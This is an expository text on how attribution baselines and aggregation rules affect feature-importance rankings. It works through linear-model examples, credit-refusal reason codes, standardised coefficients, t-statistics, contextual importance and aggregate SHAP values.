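Most of these arguments are about what a score means. Haug and colleagues tested instead whether the choice of baseline affects how well the scores pick out features that a model relies on. They used five datasets:

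| Dataset | Observations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 |
| Credit card fraud | 50,000 | 30 |
| Crime in US communities | 1,993 | 100 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 57 |
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 7,214 | 11 |

The researchers applied DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks to a small network with one hidden layer, and a general version of SHAP to a support vector machine, another type of classifier. They ran each method with six kinds of baseline. They then replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A steep fall means the method had found features that were important to the model's performance.

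The choice of baseline made a large difference, and none was best everywhere. Four did well on average: a constant, a blurred copy of the instance, a copy with normally distributed noise, and a sample of the training data. Two others, which sampled each feature uniformly from its range or used the observation furthest from the instance, often failed to beat a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better when they resemble the data, since these two can produce unusual or extreme inputs. On the fraud data, all the baselines did about equally well.

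Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous features, so each had a mean of 0 and a zero baseline was also a mean baseline for those features. Their good result for the constant therefore does not show that zero is a good default, because the experiment could not reveal the problem with x2, whose mean is far from zero.

The noisy copy adds zero-mean noise to the instance's own values, so in a linear model each feature's relevance is its coefficient times a random error. These scores contain no information about the instance, but they can still do well in this test because features with large coefficients tend to get large scores, and replacing those features with noise damages the predictions. A baseline seems to do well in this test by finding features that the model is sensitive to, which is closer to measuring global importance than to explaining one prediction. Haug and colleagues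 add that such tests ignore interactions between features and need careful interpretation.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Sometimes the reader needs a ranking for one person. When a US lender refuses someone credit, for example, it must disclose its principal reasons. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended effective 21 July 2026, interprets the rules on equal access to credit and advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It describes two acceptable methods of selecting the reasons from a credit score. Both pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average score, taken either from all applicants or from those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

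In a linear scorecard, an applicant's score on a factor is βx, and the average score is β times the factor's mean. The shortfall, which is the average score minus the applicant's score, is therefore the mean-baseline relevance with its sign reversed. The two methods differ only in the population used to calculate the mean.

To see the difference, treat the example model as a risk score and suppose the lender refuses anyone above 100. High scores now count against the applicant, so the lender looks for factors furthest above the average. The applicant in the example scores 103 and gets a refusal. Applicants at the limit of 100 score 10 points more than the average of 90. With independent normal features, the expected share of each feature in those 10 points is proportional to the variance of its contribution, which is 100 for x1, 4 for x2 and 225 for x3. The shares are 3.04, 0.12 and 6.84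 points, and subtracting them from the relevances against all applicants gives the second comparison:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −2.04 |
| x2 | 0 | −0.12 |
| x3 | 12 | 5.16 |
| Sum | 13 | 3 |

Under both methods, x3 is the main reason. But x1 counts slightly against the applicant under the first method and in the applicant's favour under the second, so a lender that had to give a second reason could name x1 only under the first.

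A zero baseline would instead make x2 the main reason, although the applicant's value of x2 is exactly average.

A separate US law on credit reports also requires a local ranking. It defines the "key factors" in a credit score as the reasons that adversely affected the particular individual's score, "listed in the order of their importance", and bases that order on each factor's effect on the score (quoted in Federal Register, 2024). A lender therefore could not comply by sending every applicant the same global ranking.

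An applicant who wants to reverse the refusal by getting from 103 down to 100 needs to know the coefficients and which features can change. The reasons for the refusal are no substitute for this information. Lowering x1 by 0.3 would be enough, even though x1 was hardly a reason for the refusal, and so would lowering x3 by 1.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They offer it to authors and reviewers as a suggestion, not as an agreed standard. Several items concern the baseline or determine how readers will understand it:

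- The output that the scores explain, such as a probability or a number of points, and whether the scores describe one input or an average over many.
- What counts as a feature, and whether the chart shows signed or absolute scores.
- The baseline. If there are many, the study should state where they came from and how many it used.
- How the method fills in missing features, and in particular whether it takes account of correlations with the known ones.

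In the example of a credit-risk model with 14 features, the report states that the 1,000 baselines come from the training data. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method divides attribution between them.

Readers need more than the word "zero" or "mean" to identify a baseline. Zero is the average of a standardised feature but may be an impossible value in the feature's original units, so readers also need to know how the analyst coded the features. The mean depends on the population and is most useful when reported as numbers. For the example instance, a sufficient note under the chart would be: "Signed relevances in output points, features in their original units, baseline (0, 20, 0) from the population mean, output at baseline 90." Printing the instance's values as well lets readers spot any feature whose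 relevance is zero only because its value equals the baseline.

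## Ranking features from the coefficients

A linear model's coefficients are the same for every instance, so they are a natural starting point for a global ranking, which has to hold for a whole population. In the example model, sorting the features by the size of their coefficients puts x1 first. Combining the coefficients with each feature's mean μ or standard deviation σ gives two other rankings, each with a different feature at the top.

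| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute coefficient | 10 | 2 | 3 | How far does the output move if the feature changes by one unit? |
| Contribution at the mean (βμ) | 0 | 40 | 0 | How much does the feature add to the average output? |
| Contribution spread | 10 | 2 | 15 | How much does the feature make outputs differ between instances? |

The contribution spread, |β|σ, is the standard deviation of a feature's term in the sum. x3 typically lies about 5 units from its mean, and each unit changes the sum by 3 points, so its term varies by about 15 points. Each unit of x1 changes the sum by more, but x1 varies by only about 1 unit.

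### Potential effect, level and dispersion

The three rules correspond to three meanings of importance that the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished in 1982. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, summarises them:

- Theoretical importance is a feature's potential effect on the outcome. Achen measures it by the raw coefficient, provided that the feature has a natural scale.
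- Level importance is what the feature adds to the average outcome, βμ.
- Dispersion importance concerns differences in the outcome. Achen measures it by the standardised coefficient, which is βσ divided by the standard deviation of the outcome.

Suppose the example model outputs a factory's weekly electricity bill, where x1 is the deviation of temperature from plan, x2 is the hours a machine runs, and x3 is the deviation of production from plan. The average bill is 90, of which 50 is fixed and 40 pays for the machine, so a manager who wants to cut the total should look at x2 first. But nearly every factory runs the machine for about 20 hours, so an auditor who wants to know why bills differ should start with x3. An engineer who can change one feature by one unit gets the largest effect from x1.

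Level importance makes sense here because zero hours means the machine is off. For a room temperature in degrees Celsius, the contribution at the mean would fail the shift test, just as zero-baseline relevance does.

According to Grömping, Achen thought that dispersion importance was seldom what researchers wanted to know, and criticised how often they reported it. That criticism is reasonable for a scientist estimating the effect of a policy, but less convincing for someone judging a finished model, who may well want to know which features make one person's prediction differ from another's.

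### The unit test

Suppose an analyst converts x1 to a unit 100 times smaller, such as from metres to centimetres. Every value of x1 becomes 100 times larger, and its coefficient falls from 10 to 0.1. All predictions stay the same, but x1 drops from first to last in the ranking by coefficient. Its contribution spread is still 10, because the standard deviation of x1 has risen from 1 to 100.

Changing the units can alter coefficients fitted to real data just as much. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) describes a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

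A formula for the horsepower of cars shows how this affects a ranking. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2025) fits the formula to data from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*.

| Feature | Coefficient | Contribution spread (horsepower) |
|---|---|---|
| Length (metres) | −13.13 | 5.8 |
| Top speed (miles per hour) | 2.466 | 68.4 |
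| Engine displacement (cubic centimetres) | 0.063 | 91.8 |

The two columns rank the features in opposite orders. Length has the largest coefficient because a metre is a big difference between cars, while a cubic centimetre is a tiny difference between engines. If displacement were measured in litres, its coefficient would be about 63, and it would rank first by either rule.

If importance means making outputs differ, a high coefficient therefore indicates high global importance only among features of comparable spread. The coefficient of x1 is 3.3 times that of x3, but the standard deviation of x3 is 5 times that of x1, so x3 has the larger contribution spread. A feature with a coefficient of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.001 would have a contribution spread of 1, half that of x2, whose coefficient is only 2.

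Features that share a unit are easier to compare, but the unit still has to suit the question. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each apple eaten per week reduces yearly visits to the doctor by 1.5, and each orange reduces them by 0.25. Apples are better per piece, but if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, a dollar spent on apples prevents 3 visits and a dollar spent on oranges prevents 5. King then adds a third feature, the person's opinion of doctors on a scale from 1 to 10. It shares no meaningful unit with fruit, so King sees no basis for comparing its coefficient with the others.

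### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Standardising the coefficients removes the effect of units. A standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when a feature rises by one of its own standard deviations. If the outcome in the example equals the model's output, its standard deviation is √(100 + 4 + 225) = 18.1, and the standardised coefficients are 0.55 for x1, 0.11 for x2 and 0.83 for x3. The size of each is the feature's contribution spread divided by the outcome's standard deviation, which is the same for every feature, so ranking by size always gives the same order as ranking by contribution spread.

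Gelman recommends routine rescaling because analysts otherwise compare coefficients in whatever units the data file uses. In one example, a model predicts which US party 989 survey respondents identified with. The raw coefficients were −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for the parents' party. Rescaling the parents' party by two standard deviations, or 3.4 units, raised its coefficient to 1.66, much larger in absolute value than the coefficient for being black.

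Gelman scales numeric features by two standard deviations to make them comparable with yes/no features. A yes/no feature that splits the population evenly has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations cover the whole step from no to yes. The choice between one and two standard deviations can affect the ranking only if some features are not rescaled in the same way, as in Gelman's method, which by default leaves yes/no features in their original coding.

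King's main objection to standardised coefficients is that they mix a feature's variance with its relationship to the outcome. King demonstrates this with three data points, in which x is 2, 4 and 4 and y is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. A fourth point, with x = 20 and y = 9.5, lies on the fitted line, so adding it leaves the slope at 0.25. But the standard deviation of x rises from 1.16 to 8.39, and the standardised coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.98.

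In epidemiology, *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) argues against treating standardised coefficients as measures of effect. If a pollutant does the same harm per unit in two cities but its level varies more in one, its standardised coefficients may differ, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the pollutant is more dangerous in one city.

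A ranking by contribution spread can also change when the same model is applied to a different population. Suppose a second hospital uses the example model, but its patients have a standard deviation of 3 for x3 instead of 5. The contribution spread of x3 falls from 15 to 9, so x1, with a spread of 10, now ranks first. This change is arguably correct for a global ranking, because x3 does less to separate patients at the second hospital, though someone who wants a fact about the formula alone will see it as a defect. The ranking's label should therefore name both the model and the population.

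The sample must also represent that population. Baguley points out that researchers calculate standardised effects from the sample's standard deviation but usually interpret them as if they applied to the population. If a study recruited mostly people with extreme values of x1, doubling the standard deviation of x1 to 2, x1 would have a contribution spread of 20 and rank above x3, and readers could not detect the problem from the coefficients alone.

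Some of the critics qualify their positions. King accepted that a standardised scale may be the natural one for some psychological and attitudinal measures, and asked researchers to decide case by case. After the political scientist Robert Luskin showed how to extract some useful information from standardised coefficients, King agreed in *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991) that Luskin had appropriately qualified several of the earlier points. Gelman concedes that rescaling does not solve the problems of causality or comparison between datasets, and recommends showing the rescaled coefficients alongside the originals.

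The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* rejects using these coefficients to compare effect sizes, even within one study. That goes too far if the question is about dispersion. In the example population, x3 does move the outputs more than x1 does, but it would be a mistake to infer that x3 has the larger effect per unit.

Sterck (2016) argues in *Beyond the Stars* that standardised coefficients are a fairly good guide to the relative importance of two features, but a poor guide to how much of the outcome one feature accounts for, because they do not add up to a fixed total. In the example they add up to 1.49, so reading 0.83 as 83 per cent would imply a total of 149 per cent.

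Contribution spread can also give a low rank to a feature that matters a great deal to a few people. Suppose an allergy adds 10 points to a patient's risk score and affects 1 per cent of patients. The allergy indicator has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its contribution spread is only about 1, less than that of x2. If we dropped the allergy from the model because of its low spread, we would underestimate every allergic patient's risk score by 10 points.

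### The t-statistic

Statistical software prints a t-statistic beside each coefficient, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) note in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* that analysts commonly rank features in linear regression by the absolute value of the t-statistic. Changing a feature's unit does not affect its t-statistic, because the coefficient and the standard error change by the same factor.

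The t-statistic is closely related to contribution spread. If the features are independent and the sample is large, the standard error is about s/(σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors and n is the number of instances. Dividing the coefficient by this gives

|t| ≈ |β|σ · √n / s

The factor √n/s is the same for every feature, so the t-statistics rank the features in the same order as the contribution spreads. But their size also depends on how much data the analyst has. If we take s to be 20 in the example, the expected values are:

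| Feature | Contribution spread | t-statistic, 100 instances | t-statistic, 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| x3 | 15 | 7.5 | 75 |

With 100 instances, the t-statistic of x2 is below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. With 10,000, it is well above the threshold, although x2 contributes no more to the output. A high t-statistic is strong evidence that a coefficient is not zero, but a feature with a small effect can also have a high t-statistic if the dataset is large enough. In *The Importance of Variable Importance*, Coleman (2022) therefore recommends measuring a feature's practical effect instead of relying on p-values, which analysts calculate from t-statistics.

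Greenwell and colleagues compare the t-statistic with their own measure, the standard deviation of the average prediction as one feature varies. In a linear model, this is the absolute value of the coefficient times the standard deviation of the feature values tried. They report that the two measures are equivalent when the features are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range. Judging by the formula above, independence seems to be enough for the two measures to rank features the same way. They no longer agree when features are correlated, because correlation makes some coefficients harder to estimate than others.

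A t-statistic requires the data used to fit the model, so an auditor who has only the formula and a sample of inputs can calculate contribution spreads but not t-statistics.

### Range and contextual importance

Instead of the standard deviation, an analyst can multiply the coefficient by the feature's range, the distance from its lowest to its highest value. The result is the most that the feature alone can change the output. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, builds a measure called contextual importance on this idea. It is calculated in three steps:

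1. Vary one feature over its whole range and hold the others at the instance's values.
2. Subtract the lowest output from the highest.
3. Divide by the range of the output when all the features can vary.

Främling distinguishes importance from influence, which corresponds to local relevance. In a student's average grade, for instance, the importance of a course is the number of credits it carries. Its influence is defined only relative to a reference for the student's grade, such as the average grade of other students.

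To test the distinction, Främling used the model 0.4·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.2·x3 + 0.1·x4, with every feature between 0 and 1, and an instance with every feature at its average of 0.5. The contextual importances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The SHAP values should all be zero, but software that estimated them by sampling returned small random numbers whose signs changed from run to run, so a bar chart of a single run would have ranked the features by noise alone.

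Främling treats the coefficients of a linear model as its feature importances. Contextual importance matches the coefficients in the test only because all four features have the same range. In the running example, the features are normally distributed, with no fixed limits, so the analyst must choose them. With limits three standard deviations either side of the mean, the output ranges are 60 for x1, 12 for x2 and 90 for x3. Dividing by their total of 162 gives contextual importances of 0.37, 0.07 and 0.56, which rank the features in the same order as the contribution spreads.

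This calculation also shows how a feature can be important and still have almost no local relevance. Främling's contextual utility places the instance's value on a scale from 0, the least favourable value, to 1, the most favourable. If high outputs are favourable, x1 = 0.1 scores 0.517, just above the midpoint of 0.5. Contextual influence is importance times the distance from that midpoint:

0.37 · (0.517 − 0.5) ≈ 0.006

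Multiplying by 162 to convert back to output points gives 1, the mean-baseline relevance of x1. The same steps give 0 for x2 and 12 for x3.

A single extreme value can distort a feature's range. Suppose a sample of 1,000 instances includes one x1 value of 20, perhaps a typing error. The range of x1 grows from about 6 to about 23, and its effect on the output grows from 60 to 230, far above the 90 for x3. The standard deviation of x1 rises only from 1 to about 1.2, so x3 still has the larger contribution spread.

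### A local method that gives a global ranking

*VARSHAP* proposes a local attribution method of the same name, which gives the same order as contribution spread in a linear model. The method adds random noise to the instance's features and measures how much the variance of the output falls when one feature returns to its actual value. It averages this change over different sets of features already held fixed, as in a Shapley value. The variance of the noise is the feature's variance in the training data times a number α, which the analyst chooses. For a linear model with independent noise, a feature's score is

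−β² · α · σ²

With α = 0.01, the scores are −1 for x1, −0.04 for x2 and −2.25 for x3. They are negative because fixing a feature reduces the variance. Because of the squaring, the score for x3 is 2.25 times the score for x1, although its contribution spread is only 1.5 times as large.

The formula does not include the instance's values. A feature with a large coefficient therefore cannot score near zero just because its value is average, but the scores also don't distinguish between applicants. Applicants with x1 = 0.1 and x1 = 2 both get −1 for x1. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid SHAP's dependence on the global distribution of the data. With the recommended noise, however, the scores for a linear model still partly depend on that distribution. Doubling the standard deviation of x3 in the training data would quadruple x3's score.

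### Fuel consumption and categorical features

Categorical features complicate all these rules, because a regression usually needs several coefficients to represent one of them. In Rousseeuw's main example, a regression predicts the fuel consumption of 297 cars, in gallons per mile, from four features. The numeric features are weight and the time taken to accelerate to 60 miles per hour. The categorical features are fuel type (petrol or diesel) and drive (front-wheel, rear-wheel or four-wheel).

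The regression represents fuel with one yes/no variable and drive with two. Diesel and four-wheel drive are the reference categories, so they have no coefficients.

| Term | Coefficient | Absolute t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (kilograms) | 0.0000113 | 6.1 |
| Acceleration time (seconds) | −0.00136 | 5.5 |
| Petrol | 0.00843 | 6.8 |
| Front-wheel drive | −0.00293 | 1.8 |
| Rear-wheel drive | −0.00027 | 0.2 |

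Ranking the features by coefficient puts petrol first and weight last. If weight were measured in tonnes, its coefficient would be 0.0113 and it would come first. For weight and acceleration time, dividing each by its standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but Rousseeuw notes that it does not show how to combine the two coefficients for drive. Those coefficients also depend on the reference category. If front-wheel drive were the reference, the coefficient of rear-wheel drive would change from −0.0003 to 0.0027, but every prediction would stay the same.

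Rousseeuw's solution is to add up all the terms that belong to one feature before measuring their spread. Each car then has a single contribution from drive: −0.0029 for front-wheel, −0.0003 for rear-wheel or 0 for four-wheel. A different reference category shifts all three by the same amount, which does not affect their standard deviation. The contribution spreads are:

| Feature | Contribution spread (gallons per mile) |
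|---|---|
| Weight | 0.00449 |
| Acceleration time | 0.00433 |
| Fuel | 0.00410 |
| Drive | 0.00140 |

Weight now comes first, but the top three are within 10 per cent of one another, so a slightly different sample of cars could easily change their order. Drive's low rank is much less likely to change. Fuel ranks first by t-statistic because it overlaps less with the other features than weight or acceleration time does, which makes its coefficient easier to estimate.

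Coleman also considers it necessary to group the variables that represent one category. Greenwell and colleagues treat categories as single features too, but estimate their standard deviation as a quarter of the range. This estimate works for roughly bell-shaped data but can be far too low for a feature with two values. For fuel, it gives 0.0021, about half the actual standard deviation.

The predictions plot shows these results with a vertical line for each feature, ordered by contribution spread. Each line marks the feature's values, and the distribution of its contributions appears beside it. All the lines share one scale in units of the output, centred on the average contribution. For example, the plot shows that raising a car's weight from the average of 1,562 kilograms to 2,000 adds about 0.005 gallons per mile, and that replacing a diesel engine with a petrol one adds about 0.008.

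The plot can also mark a single car's contributions. These are measured from the average, so they are the car's mean-baseline relevances, shown against the full spread of each feature. For a car of exactly average weight, the mark for weight would be at zero, even though weight has the largest contribution spread of any feature in the model.

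## Averaging local scores into a global ranking

Ranking by contribution spread requires a coefficient for each feature, which most machine learning models don't have. Analysts therefore build global rankings from local scores, usually by averaging the size of each feature's relevance over many instances. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work. In a linear model, we can work out exactly what these averages measure.

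### The procedure

1. Choose instances that represent the population the ranking is about.
2. Fix one baseline for all of them, such as the population mean.
3. Compute every feature's relevance for every instance.
4. Combine each feature's relevances into a single number.
5. Sort the features by that number.

The lecture slides *Global SHAP*, from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, arrange the relevances in a matrix with a row for each instance and a column for each feature, so step 4 works down the columns. According to the slides, the calculation uses only the model's predictions, so a highly ranked feature moves the predictions but may not make them more accurate.

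According to the SHAP package's documentation, the same function draws a local bar chart from one row of the matrix and a global bar chart from several. The two charts look similar, so the caption should give the number of instances.

With a mean baseline, the relevances of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, 0 and 12 for the example instance (0.1, 20, 4), and −20, 2 and 3 for a second instance, (−2, 21, 1). The mean absolute values are 10.5 for x1, 1 for x2 and 7.5 for x3. Two instances are too few for a reliable ranking, and here x1 ranks above x3 even though x3 has the larger contribution spread.

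The table shows six ways to combine the relevances φ of one feature over n instances. The results are for the whole population of the example model with a mean baseline, except the maximum, which is a typical value for 1,000 instances.

| Rule | Formula | In a linear model | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (1/n) · Σ φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | (1/n) · Σ \|φ\| | \|β\| · average distance from the mean | 8.0 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
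| Root mean square | √((1/n) · Σ φ²) | \|β\|σ | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Median absolute value | Median of \|φ\| | \|β\| · median distance from the mean | 6.7 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| Maximum | Largest \|φ\| | \|β\| · largest distance from the mean | 34 | 7 | 51 |
| Share in the top k (here k = 1) | Share of instances where \|φ\| is among the k largest | Depends on all the features | 36.6% | 1.7% | 61.7% |

The signed mean is zero for every feature because positive and negative relevances cancel. It is more useful when the baseline comes from a different population. For example, averaging the relevances of one hospital's patients against the national mean shows how much each feature raises or lowers that hospital's average prediction.

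The other five rules all rank the features in the order x3, x1, x2. The rankings match because all three features are normally distributed, so their relevances differ only in spread. The maximum also depends on the number of instances, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable. With 100,000 instances instead of 1,000, it would typically be about 45 for x1 and 68 for x3. The top-k share does not reflect how much one feature's relevance exceeds another's, and k must be smaller than the number of features. With k = 3, every feature in the example would score 100 per cent.

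### Why CIMLA uses the root mean square

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name the mean absolute value and the mean square as the two most common ways to summarise SHAP values. Ranking features by the mean square gives the same order as ranking them by its square root, but the square root is in the same units as the model's output.

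*CIMLA* (Dibaeinia and Sinha, 2023) uses the root mean square to look for changes in gene regulation, such as those between people with and without Alzheimer's disease. It trains one model on each group to predict a gene's activity, computes the SHAP values of each possible regulator under both models, and takes the root mean square of the differences.

They justify this choice with the linear case. If the features are independent, the SHAP value is β(x − μ), and its root mean square is

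√(β² · average of (x − μ)²) = |β|σ

Dibaeinia and Sinha rescale every feature to a standard deviation of 1, which reduces the contribution spread to |β|, the usual measure of importance in a linear model with rescaled features.

The mean absolute value does not have this property, because it also depends on the shape of each feature's distribution. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute value is 0.80·|β| if the feature is normally distributed, |β| if it is a yes/no feature that splits the population evenly, and only 0.20·|β| if it is a yes/no feature with 1 per cent "yes". Features whose contributions have the same spread can therefore get very different scores. The argument is convincing for linear models, but Dibaeinia and Sinha extend it to random forests and neural networks only by analogy.

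### Averaging does not repair a bad baseline

With a zero baseline, the mean absolute values in the example are 8.0 for x1, 40.0 for x2 and 12.0 for x3. x2 now ranks first, even though its contributions have the smallest spread. Adding more instances would not change this ranking, because x2 is close to 20 in nearly all of them.

The root mean square has the same problem. For a baseline value x′, its square has two parts:

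(root mean square)² = β²(μ − x′)² + β²σ²

A feature's mean squared contribution is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the distance between the baseline and the feature's mean, and the second is the squared spread of the contributions. For x2 with a zero baseline, the sum is 40² + 2² = 1,604, so the root mean square is 40.05, and almost none of it reflects differences between instances.

If the model is linear, an analyst who has only zero-baseline scores can still correct them by subtracting each column's mean before taking the root mean square. The result is the standard deviation of the scores, which is |β|σ for any fixed baseline. For the example model, this again gives 10, 2 and 15. The subtracted means, 0, 40 and 0, are the features' contributions at their mean values.

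### A rare feature with a large effect

Suppose the example model gains a fourth feature, x4, which is independent of the others, has a coefficient of 50 and is "yes" (coded 1) in 1 per cent of instances. Its mean is 0.01, so its relevance is 50 · 0.99 = 49.5 for a "yes" and 50 · (−0.01) = −0.5 for a "no". Whether x4 ranks above or below x2 depends on the rule:

| Rule | x2 | x4 | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
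| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 0.99 | x2 |
| Median absolute value | 1.3 | 0.5 | x2 |
| Largest relevance in the instance (top-1 share) | 1.6% | 1.0% | x2 |
| Root mean square | 2 | 4.97 | x4 |
| Maximum, 1,000 instances | 7 | 49.5 | x4 |

These results are all valid. x2 usually moves the prediction more than x4 does, but for one person in a hundred x4 matters more than almost any other feature. The root mean square gives x4 more weight because squaring makes large relevances count for more. It suits an analyst who is worried about large errors for a few people, while the mean absolute value is better for describing what usually drives predictions.

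The choice of instances matters more for x4 than for the other features. A random sample of 100 instances has a 37 per cent chance of containing no "yes". x4 would then have a relevance of −0.5 in every instance and would almost certainly rank last under every rule in the table. If the analyst also took the baseline from those 100 instances, the relevance of x4 would be 0 in every instance, as if the model did not use it.

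### Comparing several rankings

Okeson and colleagues found similar disagreements in real data. They trained one model on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US Census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They trained another on NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict a person's risk of dying. For each model, they ranked the features by four summaries of their SHAP values:

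- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest score to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of instances in which the feature is in the top three.

In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value (0.73) but was in the top three for only 20 per cent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value (0.43) but were in the top three for 34 per cent. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also ranked highly by typical range.

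In a linear model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, so neither range changes. But the typical range can miss a rare feature completely. The 5th and 95th percentiles of x4's scores are both −0.5, so its typical range is 0, while its full range is 50.

To find out whether several rankings help developers, Okeson and colleagues interviewed seven of the original ten participants again. Each saw a notebook with the usual mean absolute ranking and plots of the individual scores, then a second that added the other three rankings. With each notebook, participants described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and how they would start debugging it.

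Five of the seven participants looked for features on which the rankings disagreed. One of them traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another noticed patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model. One said that the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Some worried that comparing four rankings would take too long in everyday work.

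The study is small, and all participants saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the new findings may come from looking at the same model a second time. The researchers also did not score the answers for accuracy. Lower confidence is an improvement only if participants had been overconfident, which is plausible given how much the rankings differed.

### When interactions cancel

A linear model adds up separate contributions, but many models let features interact. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use a simple example with an interaction:

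m = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

If both features are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, x1 has a main effect of x1 and shares the interaction equally with x2. Its SHAP value is therefore

φ1 = x1 + x1·x2

The two parts cancel when x2 = −1. For example, at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, the main effect is 2 and x1's share of the interaction is −2, so x1 scores 0. Unlike a zero score in a linear model, this one occurs when x1 is two standard deviations from its mean.

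Partial cancellation in other instances lowers the mean absolute SHAP value. If the features are normal, the mean absolute value of φ1 is 0.93. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part before adding them, which gives 0.798 + 0.637 = 1.435. The choice of rule can change a ranking, since a third normal feature with the same standard deviation, a coefficient of 1.5 and no interactions would score 1.20 under both rules. It would rank above x1 by mean absolute SHAP value and below x1 by the alternative.

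The root mean square avoids the loss in this example. The main effect and the interaction cancel when x2 is negative and reinforce each other when it is positive, and after squaring, the cancellation and reinforcement balance exactly. The mean square of φ1 is therefore 2, with 1 from the main effect and 1 from the interaction.

Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative still lacks a theoretical justification. Computing it exactly is feasible only when the model is built from parts that each involve few features, as in some tree-based models. For a linear model, it gives the same result as the mean absolute SHAP value because the model has no interactions to separate.

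### A zero average for a feature the model uses

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features deserve further study. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites a study of wastewater treatment that selected 4 of 32 features this way. The paper proves that a low average does not make a feature safe to discard. The model's output may depend on a feature even if its SHAP value is zero for every instance in the data.

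Their main counterexample has data on a ring, and they found it with a linear program, a standard optimisation method. A smaller example, constructed here, shows how the failure works. Let x1 be A, B or C, and let x2 be 0 or 1. Only three combinations occur in the data:

| x1 | Output if x2 = 0 | Output if x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (25% of the data) | −3 (never occurs) |
| B | −1 (25% of the data) | 3 (never occurs) |
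| C | 0 (never occurs) | 0 (50% of the data) |

The output depends on x1. When x2 is 0, changing x1 from A to B lowers the output from 1 to −1, and both combinations occur in the data.

The SHAP value of x1 for the instance (A, 0) is x1's contribution to the output, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. The average output over the data is 0.

- If x1 comes first, x2 is still unknown and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected output becomes (1 − 3)/2 = −1, a change of −1.
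- If x1 comes second, x2 is already known to be 0. The expected output before revealing x1 is 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · (−1) + 0.5 · 0 = 0, and afterwards it is 1, a change of +1.

The average of −1 and +1 is 0. The same calculation gives +1 and −1 for (B, 0), and 0 and 0 for (C, 1), so x1 scores zero on all the data. The outputs of −3 and 3 make these zero scores possible. Those outputs belong to combinations that never occur, but SHAP still uses them when it fills in x2 without regard to x1.

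Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one extra step before the usual calculation:

1. Put the data in a table with a row for each instance and a column for each feature.
2. Shuffle every column separately, so that the values in a row no longer belong together.
3. Compute SHAP values for the rows of the shuffled table, also using that table to fill in unknown features.
4. Average the absolute values for each feature.

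Shuffling adds the missing combinations. In the small example, (A, 1) and (B, 1) would each make up about an eighth of a large shuffled table. The SHAP value of x1 is −2 for the first and 2 for the second, so the mean absolute value rises from 0 to about 0.5.

They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on that feature on those combinations. The guarantee is weaker when the average is small but not zero. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, if a feature's average is at most ε, then some function without that feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε on the shuffled distribution. With 10 features and an average of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical error of up to about 0.3. A similar result, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for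 KernelSHAP, a popular approximation of SHAP values.

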